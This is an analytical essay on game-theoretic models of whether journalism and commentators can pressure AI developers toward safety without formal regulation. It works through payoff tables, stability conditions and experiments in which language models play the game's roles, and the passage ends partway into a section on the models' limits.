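# Nataliya Balabanova and colleagues on media scrutiny as soft regulation of AI

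## The claim and the model behind it

In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2026) argue that media scrutiny can act as "soft" regulation of AI, which puts pressure on developers without legal penalties. Journalists and other commentators investigate AI companies, or the bodies that oversee them, and tell the public which products to trust. A developer that expects a bad report to drive away customers has a reason to make its product safe, even in a country where nobody can fine it. Balabanova and colleagues contrast this with formal, or "hard", regulation, in which an authorised regulator carries out checks and issues fines. Many regions still lack such regulation.

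Balabanova and colleagues also note that how far the claim holds depends on what reporting costs and how accurate it is. If investigating costs too much, commentators guess instead, and a recommendation that is right only half the time gives a developer no reason to spend anything on safety.

The paper has 18 authors, listed alphabetically, so Nataliya Balabanova, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, comes first. The corresponding author is The Anh Han of Teesside University. The group wrote the paper during a workshop on modelling AI governance, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. A preprint appeared in March 2025, and *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* accepted the paper on 29 April 2026 and published it online the next day.

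Between those dates, the same 18 people published a second paper, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, with Henrique Correia da Fonseca of the University of Lisbon as first author. It appeared in the proceedings of the Artificial Life conference, held in Kyoto in October 2025. The first paper always includes a regulator, even if an idle one. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) remove the regulator and ask whether media alone can do its job. The second paper extends the first, but it is not an independent check because the same people wrote both.

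### The gap in the earlier model

The idea of giving the media a part in AI governance is older than either paper. In *The stuff we swim in*, Powers, Linnyk and colleagues criticized what they saw as the standard picture, a triangle in which regulators certify AI systems, developers comply, and users trust the product because they trust the other two. In their view, regulators move too slowly for this to work alone, and have interests of their own. They wanted to add two more actors, academia and the "commentariat", which they described as "basically the fourth estate". Han and Simon Powers co-wrote both that article and the media papers. The article was conceptual and did not explain what would make a commentator do the job well.

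The mathematics came from a different line of work. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) had modelled the relation between users, developers and regulators as a game. Nine of its eleven authors later co-wrote the media papers. In each round of the game, one user, one developer and one regulator meet. The user adopts an AI product or refuses it. The developer builds a safe product at extra cost, or an unsafe one. The regulator pays to enforce the rules, or fails to enforce them properly.

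In the basic version of the model, regulators always end up neglecting enforcement. Enforcing the rules costs them money and earns them nothing, because users cannot tell a diligent regulator from a lazy one. Developers then skip the safety work because they face no fines. Heavier fines do not help, since no one imposes them. Users adopt unsafe AI if it is still worth something to them, and refuse AI altogether if it harms them.

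Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. One was for governments to pay regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they catch. This works up to a point, but once developers behave, there is nobody left to catch, so enforcement no longer earns regulators anything and unsafe products return. In some of their simulations, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

The other repair was conditional trust, in which users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. The regulator receives funding only when users adopt, so a lazy regulator loses its income. With funding of 4 units and an enforcement cost of 0.5, this can produce diligent regulators, safe products and willing users together, but it fails when enforcement costs 5, more than the regulator's whole funding. In the version published in *Applied Mathematics and Computation* in January 2026, Alalawi and colleagues still conclude that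 conditional trust works provided that regulation is not too expensive.

The model assumes that regulators' reputations are public, without explaining how users would learn which regulators are good. Alalawi and colleagues noticed this gap and suggested that academics and commentators could supply the information, and that a later model could add them as another population. The first media paper does this for commentators. It also gives them their own costs and temptations, so good information is no longer guaranteed.

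### Evolutionary game theory

Game theory studies choices whose payoff depends on what other people choose. Its evolutionary branch grew out of biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* recounts an early case, Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Whichever sex is rarer does better on average, so the ratio settles at equal numbers without anyone planning it. R. C. Lewontin first applied game theory explicitly to evolution in 1961, and John Maynard Smith added the notion of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972.

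With companies and consumers, copying takes the place of breeding. From time to time an agent compares itself with another member of its own population, developer with developer or user with user, and the more the other one earns, the likelier the agent is to switch to that behaviour. The media paper uses a standard formula for this. If agent A earns f_A and agent B earns f_B, then A copies B with probability

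p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where β measures how strongly earnings guide the choice. At β = 0 copying is a coin flip whatever anyone earns. At β = 0.1, the value in the paper's simulations, a developer earning 0 copies one earning 3.5 about 59% of the time, and the copying goes the other way about 41% of the time. So success spreads, but slowly and with a good deal of noise.

In very large populations the noise averages out and an equation describes the drift. If y is the share of developers who build safe products, then

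rate of change of y = y(1 − y) × (earnings of safe developers − earnings of unsafe developers).

The share choosing safety rises while safety has the higher payoff and falls while it has the lower one. The share stops changing when everyone makes the same choice, because there is no one different to copy.

A stable state is a mix of behaviours to which the populations return after a small disturbance. Four populations with two choices each have sixteen uniform combinations, in which all members of each population behave alike. Such a combination is stable when, in every population, a member who switched alone would earn less. Balabanova and colleagues also simulated finite populations, usually of 100 agents each, in which agents occasionally choose at random. No state is permanent in these simulations, so the authors report the share of time each behaviour prevails.

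Balabanova and colleagues use an evolutionary model for two reasons. Data on how AI rules perform are scarce, and most of the debate about regulation, as Alalawi and colleagues complained, has been qualitative and yields no formal predictions. An evolutionary model yields such predictions without assuming that people are fully rational or fully informed. However, Balabanova and colleagues chose the payoff values themselves, so the model can show that a mechanism is coherent and which quantities it is sensitive to, but not that real newspapers and AI companies meet the conditions for a favourable outcome.

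### Four populations and their payoffs

Balabanova and colleagues keep the users, developers and regulators of the earlier game and add commentators. Each agent has two options:

- A user follows the commentator's recommendation, or refuses AI altogether.
- A developer builds a safe product, or an unsafe one.
- A regulator enforces the rules, or does not.
- A commentator pays to find out the truth, or guesses.

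The paper has two versions of the game, one in which commentators investigate developers and one in which they investigate regulators. In both, investigations always get the facts right, and only commentators who guess make mistakes. Users cannot choose to ignore the commentators and adopt AI regardless, so the model gives the media a great deal of power by assumption.

The parameters are as follows, with the values from the authors' calculations for very large populations.

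| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b_U | User's benefit from adopting a safe product | 4 |
| ε (epsilon) | Fraction of b_U that an unsafe product yields; negative if it does harm | 0.2 or −0.1 |
| b_P | Developer's income when a user adopts | 4 |
| c_P | Developer's extra cost of making the product safe | 0.5 |
| b_R | Regulator's funding, received only when a user adopts | 4 |
| c_R | Regulator's cost of enforcing | 0.5 or 5 |
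| u | Fine on an unsafe developer | 1.5 |
| v | Regulator's cost of imposing the fine | 0.5 |
| b_fo | Regulator's reward for catching an unsafe developer | 1 |
| c_I | Commentator's investigation cost | 0.5 or 5 |
| b_I | Commentator's reward for a correct recommendation | varies |
| c_w | Commentator's penalty for a wrong one | 1 |
| p_w | Probability that a guessing commentator is wrong | 0.5 |

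The sign of epsilon determines whether users can have a reason to refuse AI. At 0.2, an unsafe product is still worth 0.8 to its user, a fifth of what a safe one is worth, so even a badly advised user has no reason to give up on AI. At −0.1, the same product leaves its user 0.4 worse off, so refusing can make sense. In both cases, the harm falls only on the person who adopts the product.

The regulator's funding is also odd. An income that depends on adoption suits a private auditor funded by fees better than a public agency funded by taxes, though Alalawi and colleagues partly had private audit firms in mind. The commentator's reward and penalty represent reputation. They also depend on having an audience, so if users refuse AI altogether, a commentator who investigates still incurs c_I and gets nothing back.

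### One encounter in numbers

In the version where commentators investigate developers, one case has a user who follows recommendations and a regulator who does not enforce. The user's benefit and the developer's income are both 4, and safety costs 0.5.

Suppose first that the commentator investigates. If the developer has built a safe product, the commentator recommends it and the user adopts it. The user gains 4, and the developer earns 4 from the sale minus the 0.5 it spent on safety, or 3.5. If the product is unsafe, the commentator warns against it, the user doesn't adopt it, and both user and developer get 0.

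If the commentator instead guesses, with even odds of being wrong, they recommend a safe product half the time. The user then gains 2 on average, and the developer earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The commentator recommends an unsafe product just as often, so its developer earns 2. Its user gains 0.4 on average if epsilon is 0.2 and loses 0.2 if epsilon is −0.1. The unsafe developer therefore earns 0.5 more, which is the cost of safety.

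A regulator who enforces would change the second case. The fine of 1.5 applies only when a user has adopted the product, which happens half the time, so it lowers the unsafe developer's average payoff by 0.75.

| Developer's average earnings | Safe product | Unsafe, no enforcement | Unsafe, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator investigates | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Commentator guesses | 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 |

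When the commentator guesses, then, safety is the developer's better option only because of formal regulation, and by a margin of just 0.25. The regulator does not affect the developer's calculation when the commentator investigates.

Real commentators would be a mixture. If a share x of them investigate, the rest guess, and no regulator enforces, a safe developer's average advantage is 3.5x − 0.5(1 − x), or 4x − 0.5. That is positive when more than one commentator in eight investigates. The threshold is low largely because of how the game is set up. No customer buys after a warning, so the developer loses the entire sale, which is worth 4, well over twice the fine. If some users ignored bad press, the share of investigators would have to be higher.

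Whether even one commentator in eight investigates depends on the payoffs. If a correct recommendation earns a commentator 1 and a wrong one loses 1, guessing has no cost and breaks even on average. A commentator who investigates is always right and earns 1 minus the cost of investigating, a profit of 0.5 at the lower cost in the table and a loss of 4 at the higher one.

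## Investigating developers or investigating regulators

Balabanova and colleagues also ran a version of their model in which every commentator investigates and reports the facts, and only users, developers and regulators can change their behaviour. Whether commentators would choose to investigate is a separate problem, which depends on what investigating costs them. When they always do, the outcome depends a good deal on whom they investigate.

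A commentator who investigates developers recommends safe products and warns against unsafe ones. One who investigates regulators bases their advice only on the regulator's conduct, recommending AI if the regulator enforces the rules and warning against it if not. The table shows what the user, the developer and the regulator earn, in that order, when the user follows the advice, with an enforcement cost of 0.5 and an epsilon of 0.2.

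| Developer and regulator | Media report on the developer | Media report on the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, enforcing | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Safe, idle | 4, 3.5, 4 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| Unsafe, enforcing | 0, 0, −0.5 | 0.8, 2.5, 4 |
| Unsafe, idle | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The columns differ in two rows. When a safe developer works under an idle regulator, a report on the developer leads to a sale, but after a report on the regulator the developer loses that sale through no fault of its own. When an unsafe developer works under an enforcing regulator, a report on the developer stops the sale, but after a report on the regulator the sale goes ahead and the developer's only penalty is the fine.

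### Media as a substitute for the regulator

Commentators who guess with even odds recommend safe and unsafe products equally often, so only the share x who investigate developers affects a developer's choice. If all users follow the advice and no regulator enforces, safety pays when

x × b_P > c_P

At b_P = 4 and c_P = 0.5, this threshold is one commentator in eight, or 12.5%, as in the earlier example. It depends on the cost of safety as a share of the income from a sale. If safety work took half of that income, half the commentators would have to investigate. The threshold also depends on how many users follow the advice. If only half of them do, an investigation reaches half as many customers, and the threshold doubles from one in eight to one in four.

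Regulators, meanwhile, have no incentive to enforce. They receive funding of 4 whenever a user adopts a product, and in this version adoption depends on what commentators find out about the developer. Enforcement costs 0.5, so regulators who enforce earn 3.5 while idle ones earn 4. The government's reward for catching an unsafe developer does not help, because it applies only if a user has adopted the unsafe product, and no well-informed user does. Idleness therefore spreads as regulators imitate their higher-earning colleagues.

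At the paper's standard values, regulators have no incentive to enforce even if all commentators guess and all developers are unsafe, so it would be too strong to say that good journalism causes their inaction. Half of the unsafe products then find a buyer, and in those cases an enforcing regulator gains the reward of 1 minus the 0.5 cost of imposing the fine. That averages 0.25 per encounter, less than the enforcement cost of 0.5. Regulators would step in when the media fail only if the reward were above 1.5, and only then would informative media drive them out again. At the standard values, if commentators stopped investigating, developers would drop safety and regulators would stay idle.

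As long as the reporting holds up, however, the result is stable. Commentators investigate, users follow their advice, developers build safe products and regulators do nothing. A user who left this arrangement would lose 4, and a developer who switched to an unsafe product would fall from 3.5 to 0. A regulator who started to enforce would fall from 4 to 3.5. A commentator who started to guess would also lose, provided that

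c_I < p_w × (b_I + c_w)

The right-hand side is a commentator's average loss from guessing, because with probability p_w they miss the reward for a correct recommendation and incur the penalty for a wrong one. The simulations of finite populations gave the same overall result, and Balabanova and colleagues conclude from them that factual reports on developers remove the need for formal regulation.

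The preprint's list of stable states omits this one and instead includes a state in which commentators investigate, users follow them, regulators enforce and developers are unsafe. That state cannot be stable, because any developer in it could raise its payoff from 0 to 3.5 by making its product safe. The preprint also gives a table of eigenvalues, which are negative if a small disturbance dies away and positive if it grows. Two of the four eigenvalues for the listed state are positive. All four for the omitted state are negative, as long as investigating has a net benefit and safety costs less than a sale brings in. The list contains an error, but the paper's conclusions agree with the table.

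The regulators in this state do nothing, so removing them from the model, as Correia da Fonseca and colleagues did, is a small change.

### Media as a watchdog on the regulator

When commentators investigate regulators, they provide the public reputations that Alalawi and colleagues had assumed. The regulator's funding now depends on the commentators' reports. Facing a safe developer, an enforcing regulator earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and an idle one earns nothing. Unlike a reward for catching offenders, this income continues once developers behave safely, so enforcement can last.

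The fine then has to do the work that the lost sale did before. A user who hears that the regulator is diligent adopts the product whether or not it is safe. The developer therefore earns 3.5 with a safe product and 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 with an unsafe one, a gap equal to the fine minus the cost of safety. If only a share w of regulators enforce, safety pays when

w × u > c_P

which at the standard values means one regulator in three. The threshold is higher than the one in eight for commentators because the fine is 1.5 and a lost sale is worth 4.

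A state in which commentators investigate, users trust, developers are safe and regulators enforce is stable under three conditions:

- enforcement costs the regulator less than its funding (c_R < b_R);
- safety costs the developer less than the fine (c_P < u);
- investigating pays, by the same inequality as before.

If the fine is too small, good reporting is not enough to make developers build safe AI. With a fine of 0.4, an unsafe developer would earn 3.6 and a safe one 3.5. If unsafe AI is still worth something to users, the populations can then settle in a state where the media are honest and regulators enforce the rules, but developers keep building unsafe AI and pay the fine.

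The outcome is worse when enforcement costs more than the regulator's funding, and honest media can't make up for the shortfall. At c_R = 5, a regulator that enforces the rules gets 4 − 5 = −1 even with a safe developer and a trusting user, so it does better by not enforcing them. Commentators truthfully report the lack of enforcement, and users who listen to them don't adopt AI. Safe developers then bear the cost of safety without any customers, so they abandon safety too.

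Balabanova and colleagues tie this failure in their simulations to cases where regulation is costly and unsafe AI is still slightly useful to users. According to their payoff table, the cost of regulation alone is enough to cause it. Their numerical solutions for very large populations support this, since the two versions of the game behave similarly except when investigation costs little and enforcement costs 5. Under those conditions, reports on developers can still produce safe AI because their effect doesn't depend on the regulator.

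Balabanova and colleagues consider which kind of investigation is more effective but don't rank the two outright. Investigating developers looks more effective in their results because the penalty is larger and fewer conditions have to hold. Some of that advantage comes from the setup of the game, in which each encounter has one regulator and one developer, and investigating either costs the same. In practice one regulator oversees many companies, so a single good story about it could affect all of them. Journalists may also find it easier to check whether an agency carries out its audits than whether a complicated AI product is safe.

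### When unsafe AI harms its users

In the paper's main figures for commentators who choose their own behaviour, epsilon is 0.2, so even users whose commentators guess do better on average than those who refuse AI. The share of users who follow the advice keeps growing, and Balabanova and colleagues describe such users as "naive". They also proved, for the version in which commentators investigate developers, that the four populations cannot all settle in a mixed state when epsilon is between 0 and 1. This is because users always gain by following the advice, so they do not stay divided.

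This changes when unsafe AI does harm. At epsilon = −0.1, both versions of the game have a stable state in which users refuse AI, developers build unsafe products, regulators are idle and commentators guess. Anyone who changed strategy alone would lose. A user who started following the commentators would lose 0.2 on average, and a developer who made its product safe would lose 0.5 and sell nothing. A regulator or commentator who did their job would get no adoption or audience in return for the effort.

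The favourable states also remain stable, because none of their conditions involves epsilon. The populations' final state therefore depends on their starting shares. In the version with reports on developers, if the investigation cost is 0.5 and the commentator's reward and penalty are both 1, investigating is worthwhile only if more than half of the users follow advice. If 40% of users follow advice, 10% of commentators investigate and 5% of developers are safe at the start, the payoff table implies that all three shares fall. Each decline weakens the incentive for the other two behaviours, until adoption stops. If the shares start at 60%, 30% and 30% instead, all three keep rising towards safe products and full adoption.

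Epsilon matters most when the reporting fails. If unsafe AI is slightly useful, users keep adopting it. If it is harmful, they leave the market and the commentators lose their audience. Leaving protects users from harm but gives developers no reason to improve, since a developer that improved would still have no customers. The model fixes one value of epsilon for everybody, but real markets for AI probably contain both sorts of product, and users may not know which sort they have.

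### Language models as players

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, presented an open-source program for running games between language models. Balabanova and colleagues used it to compare their equations with the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Four agents, all running on the same model, played the user, developer, regulator and commentator. The prompt described the four roles in a few sentences, listed everyone's payoffs for all sixteen combinations of choices, and told the model to maximise its own rewards and answer only with its choice.

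Each game lasted one round, with no communication between the agents. They could not copy a more successful neighbour or learn from a bad experience, so the experiment tested single decisions and not the spread of behaviour that the theory is about. (*Trust or Check?*, a paper from 2026, deals with repeated contact between users and developers.)

The choices had neutral labels, "Option A" and "Option B", so that loaded words such as "trust" wouldn't influence the answers. The printed prompt doesn't show which option stands for which behaviour, so a model has to work it out from the payoffs. For the user, developer and regulator, the description lists the two behaviours in the opposite order from the options, so a model that assumed the orders matched could easily have picked the opposite behaviour by mistake.

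Many of the results still agreed with the theory. Commentators investigated when the reward for a correct recommendation was high enough, and when there was no reward, a larger penalty for mistakes made them more willing to investigate. When commentators investigated developers, most developers were safe and regulators were always idle. GPT-4o's commentators investigated more often than Mistral Large's. But the language models were given a list of payoffs, so choosing the option with the higher payoff mainly shows that they can read the list. An editor deciding whether to spend months on an investigation has no such list, and neither does a company wondering how many customers it would lose over a bad story.

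There were also discrepancies with the theory. When commentators investigated regulators, most regulators were still idle, though slightly fewer with Mistral Large, and Balabanova and colleagues count this as a mismatch. Its seriousness depends on the cost of enforcement. The paper's sample prompt, which is for the version with reports on developers, sets that cost at 5. If the other version used the same figure, the theory predicts idle regulators. Balabanova and colleagues also describe the developers in that version as "more exploitable" than expected. They seem to mean that developers were less often safe, since they explain the result by the fact that nobody was investigating developers. Users adopted AI throughout. Balabanova and colleagues attribute this to an epsilon of 0.2, but the payoffs in the sample prompt correspond to −0.1.

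A companion experiment, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), gives more reason for caution. It had the same two models play a game with users, developers and regulators but no media. In one version, users knew the regulator's reputation and acted on it. That version has the same payoffs as the media game when every commentator reports truthfully on regulators, so it effectively tests the watchdog arrangement.

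In single-round games, GPT-4o's agents tended towards trust, safe products and enforcement whether enforcement cost 0.5 or 5. Mistral Large's agents tended towards refusal, unsafe products and idle regulators at both costs. GPT-4o therefore matched the theory only at the lower cost, and Mistral Large only at the higher one. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's agents dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues warn that the choice of model has "a profound impact" on the results, and they compare it to drawing different samples of people for an experiment.

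One problem is that the models' choices depend on more than the game's payoffs. Buscemi and colleagues tested FAIRGAME on two textbook games, collecting 72,000 decisions from four models in five languages. The choices varied with the language of the prompt and the personality the researchers assigned to each agent. One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. When the researchers disguised it as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, the models still identified it when asked.

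In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues later multiplied all the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. This scaling doesn't change which choice has the higher payoff in any situation, but it changed how often the models cooperated. The wording and language of the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

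## What investigation costs and how accurate it must be

Commentators in the first paper's model investigate only when that earns them more than guessing.

### When an outlet has a reason to investigate

When all users follow advice, investigating pays if it costs less than the average loss from guessing, p_w × (b_I + c_w). If only a share s of users follow it, rewards and penalties shrink to that share while the investigation cost stays the same, so the condition becomes

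s × p_w × (b_I + c_w) > c_I

Suppose that all users follow advice, a guess is wrong half the time, and the penalty is 1. At an investigation cost of 0.5, any reward above 0 is enough. At a cost of 5, the reward must exceed 9, more than twice what a developer earns from a sale.

Real stories about AI differ at least as much in how much effort they take to uncover. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention a post that went viral in May 2024, showing that Google's new AI search answers had suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. Anyone using the search engine could have found that. They also mention a story by the news site Vox, which depended on leaked documents and revealed that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company. Both companies changed their practices afterwards.

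The share of users who listen to commentators, s, multiplies the whole left-hand side of the condition, so nobody investigates without an audience. With an investigation cost of 0.5 and a reward of 5, one user in six has to listen. If the reward falls to 0.5, two in three must. The model probably underestimates large outlets' incentive to investigate, because the commentator incurs the cost c_I for every encounter with a single user, whereas a newspaper pays for an investigation once and can sell it to a million readers. The model is more realistic for a small outlet or one that covers an obscure product.

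Commentators also have less reason to investigate when their guesses are usually right. If guesses are wrong one time in ten, and the reward and penalty are both 1, investigating gains a commentator 0.2 and costs 0.5. Whether this matters depends on why the guesses are good. In the model, a guess that is right 90% of the time is equally accurate for safe and unsafe products, so with no regulator enforcing, a safe developer's payoff averages 3.1 and an unsafe one's 0.4. Such guesses give developers almost as strong an incentive to be safe as an investigation does.

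A commentator could also be right nine times in ten by recommending every product when nine in ten are safe. Such a commentator gives developers no reason to be safe. The model leaves this case out because it keeps p_w fixed regardless of how many developers are safe. This case seems more likely in practice, and the readers in the second paper face a version of it.

### Paying for accuracy or making it cheaper

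Balabanova and colleagues simulated all four populations together, with commentators free to stop investigating. They mainly report runs with an investigation cost of 5, which they consider less realistic than 0.5 but a harder test. When both the reward for a correct report and the penalty for a wrong one were low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Raising both restored factual reporting and made it harder for developers to skip safety work.

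Balabanova and colleagues describe their findings at a cost of 0.5 as very similar. This can only mean that the same pattern appears at much lower rewards, because the condition above puts the turning point at a reward of 0 for this cost and 9 for the higher one. Their calculations for very large populations include a reward of 5, which is more than enough at the lower cost but far too little at the higher cost, where investigating for that reward gains a commentator at most 3.

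Balabanova and colleagues conclude from the inequality that governance has to manage both the incentives for good commentary and its costs. To reduce the costs, they recommend transparency from developers and regulators as well as from the AI systems themselves. An outlet has less to investigate if it can read a company's safety tests or an agency's inspection records.

The inequality suggests that transparency is more efficient than larger rewards. When guesses are wrong half the time, reducing the investigation cost by one unit has the same effect as increasing the reward by two. Cutting the cost from 5 to 2 lowers the reward a commentator needs from 9 to 3. However, the model has no variable for transparency, so the simulations did not test the reasonable assumption that disclosure lowers the cost of investigating. Companies can also disclose so much, or so selectively, that checking the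 information takes longer.

Raising the penalty has the same effect on the inequality as raising the reward. But commentators in the model have to recommend something, whereas a real outlet that fears being wrong can stop writing about AI, so I expect raising the penalty to work less well in practice.

Nobody in the first paper pays the reward, which stands for reputation. The second paper gives the bill to the reader.

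### A market with readers and no regulator

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues model two evolving populations, users and developers. Users choose between two media outlets, which do not evolve. The reliable outlet judges a developer correctly with probability q, its accuracy, and following it costs the user c_i. This access cost represents the expense of investigating, which the outlet passes on to its readers in some form. The other outlet is free and guesses, so it is right half the time.

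A user can follow either outlet, adopt every AI product, or refuse them all. The user gains b_u from adopting a safe product and loses c_u, a larger amount, from adopting an unsafe one. The developer earns b_c from each adoption and pays c_c to make the product safe.

The table gives average payoffs for one set of values from the paper: q = 0.9, b_u = 0.4, c_u = 0.8, b_c = 0.4, c_i = 0.05 and c_c = 0.2.

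| User's behaviour | User, safe product | User, unsafe product | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Adopts everything | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Follows the free outlet | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Follows the reliable outlet | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

In the first three rows the unsafe developer earns 0.2 more, which is the cost of safety. Those users treat safe and unsafe products alike. Only a reader of the reliable outlet makes a difference: they adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, so being safe raises a developer's chance of a sale by 2q − 1. If a share r of users follow the reliable outlet, safety pays when

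r × (2q − 1) × b_c > c_c

This is the first paper's condition for media without a regulator, with an added factor for mistakes. The factor is 1 for an outlet that is always right, 0.8 at 90% accuracy, and 0 at 50%, where no number of readers would help.

Followers of the free outlet earn exactly half of what blind adopters earn. They would do better adopting everything when blind adoption is profitable, and refusing everything when it loses money. In the paper's runs they die out quickly. Most of the readers who leave the reliable outlet stop consulting any outlet at all.

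### When readers want the reliable outlet

Let y be the share of developers who are safe. A reader of the reliable outlet does better than someone who refuses AI when

0.36y − 0.08(1 − y) > 0.05

The first term is what they gain from safe products the outlet recommends, and the second is what they lose on unsafe products it wrongly recommends. The inequality holds when y is above about 30%. Below that, there are too few safe products to justify the price.

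Compared with someone who adopts everything, the reader avoids nine unsafe products in ten but misses one safe product in ten. That is worth the price when

0.72(1 − y) − 0.04y > 0.05

which holds when y is below about 88%. Above that, there is too little left to catch. Users therefore gain from the reliable outlet only while between 30% and 88% of developers are safe.

The same calculations for other values of q show that accuracy affects both conditions. "Impossible" means that developers would not gain from being safe even if every user read the reliable outlet.

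| Accuracy | Readers needed if safety costs 0.1 | Readers needed if safety costs 0.2 | Share of safe developers at which reading pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | impossible | impossible | 66–67% |
| 70% | 63% | impossible | 56–75% |
| 80% | 42% | 83% | 44–82% |
| 90% | 31% | 63% | 30–88% |
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 13–94% |

How accurate an outlet must be depends on how much safety costs the developer. If safety takes a quarter of the developer's income from a sale, an outlet that is right 70% of the time can be useful. If safety takes half, accuracy has to be above 75% even when everybody reads the outlet. In the simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, the accuracy needed for cooperation also rises with the cost of safety and with the cost of access.

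### Vigilance and blind adoption

Even a perfectly accurate outlet loses its readers once 94% of developers are safe. With nobody checking, a developer who drops safety keeps all its customers and saves the expense, so the model never settles into a state where everyone builds and adopts safe AI. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that such a state would be stable only if safe products were cheaper to make than unsafe ones.

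What they found instead was a cycle. With the values in the first table above, it runs as follows:

1. Many users follow the reliable outlet. Once they exceed 63% of all users, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones, and safety spreads.
2. More than 88% of developers become safe. Users who adopt everything now earn more than readers, and others copy them.
3. Readers fall below 63%. Unsafe developers earn more, and their number grows at the expense of the trusting users.
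4. Safe developers fall below 88%. Following the reliable outlet becomes worthwhile again, and readers return.

The populations circle around a point where 88% of developers are safe, 63% of users read the reliable outlet and the rest adopt blindly. The share of safe developers at this point depends on the outlet's access cost and accuracy, and on what is at stake for users. The cost of safety affects only the share of users who read the outlet. Subsidising safety work would therefore leave the share of safe developers at 88%, but fewer readers would be needed to keep it there. Lowering the access cost would raise the share of safe developers, to a limit of about 95% if the outlet were free.

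### Costs that end cooperation

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues summarise each run with what they call the cooperation rate, the average of the share of developers who build safe products and the share of users who adopt. The measure is crude, because a market in which everybody adopts unsafe products scores 0.5.

Balabanova and colleagues kept accuracy at 0.9 and both the cost of safety and the access cost at 0.1, except when varying them. Cooperation broke down when the cost of safety rose above roughly 0.25 or the access cost above roughly 0.35. The limit on the cost of safety is plausible because, by the developers' condition, a cost of 0.25 would require 78% of users to read the reliable outlet, and above 0.32 safety would not be worthwhile for developers even if every user read it.

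Reading is worthwhile only if the access cost is no more than 0.21. It is most valuable when two-thirds of developers are safe, the point at which blind adoption breaks even. A reader then gains 0.24 from safe products and loses about 0.03 on unsafe ones. If the access cost exceeds the difference, users do better by adopting everything or refusing everything, whatever developers do. The reliable outlet should then lose its readers, and developers should lose their reason to be safe.

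The paper does not explain why cooperation lasts up to 0.35. The runs may have ended too soon. When safety costs very little, developers abandon it slowly, so a run of limited length can show high cooperation that would eventually have disappeared. The equations as printed would slow the decline further, because they compare safe developers with the average developer rather than with unsafe ones, and that difference is tiny when nearly all developers are safe. 0.21 is the safer figure for lasting cooperation at these values.

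### Collapse and escape

The model has one stable state, in which all developers are unsafe and all users refuse AI. A single user who started reading the reliable outlet would pay for it and still occasionally adopt an unsafe product. The first paper's model has the same stable state when unsafe AI does harm.

Small differences at the start can determine whether the populations end in this state or cycle. In one pair of runs, with the values from the first table, they cycled when 50% of developers were safe at the beginning and collapsed when 45% were. In the paper's standard set-up, the four kinds of user are equally common at first, so only 25% read the reliable outlet. That is below the 63% that safety requires, so the share of safe developers starts to fall at once. The outcome then depends on whether enough users take up the reliable outlet before that share drops below 30%.

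Correia da Fonseca and colleagues then tried 1,172,286 starting points, with both costs at 0.1. Of these, 38.6% collapsed, and the average cooperation rate across all runs was 0.54. If the collapsed runs count as roughly zero, the others averaged about 0.88, close to the 0.87 calculated from the payoffs at the balance point. So markets in this model mostly do well or fail completely, and few end up near the average. The 38.6% figure gives every starting point equal weight, and nobody knows where AI markets start, so it is not the probability that a real market would collapse.

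Collapse is less likely to be permanent in small populations. In simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, the boundaries between success and failure were less sharp but in much the same places. With an access cost of 0.05 and a safety cost of 0.1, populations of this size that started in the collapsed state consistently escaped it and reached high cooperation.

Chance makes this possible, because agents often copy strategies that do slightly worse than their own. In the collapsed state, a reader of the reliable outlet is only 0.13 worse off than someone who refuses AI, and at the paper's selection strength β, an agent who compares the two still copies the reader about 47% of the time. Safe developers get copied at almost the same rate. Both groups can therefore grow by chance until each makes the other profitable. The paper reports that its simulation results also hold at stronger selection,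 provided that agents choose a strategy at random in at least one update in ten. That rate is much higher than in the escape runs, where it was one in a hundred for users and one in fifty for developers.

Escape also requires that the reliable outlet still exists. In the second paper, it stays open at the same price and accuracy even when it has no readers. Under the first paper's condition, a commentator without an audience stops investigating. A newspaper that laid off its technology reporters while everyone trusted AI could not rehire them immediately when unsafe products came back, so readers who wanted advice again would find only the outlet that guesses. Neither paper models an outlet that depends on its readers' payments, so it is unknown how many of the cycles would continue if it went bankrupt.

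## Stated limits and evidence from outside the models

Several assumptions in the two media papers favour the press, and Balabanova and colleagues acknowledge most of them. The most important assumption is about who suffers when AI is unsafe.

### Harm, bias and competing sources

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues consider only harm to the immediate user of a product, such as a patient who gets bad advice from a health chatbot or someone whose private ChatGPT conversations leak. They write that covering copyright violations, biased decisions against minorities or political polarisation would require a substantially different model.

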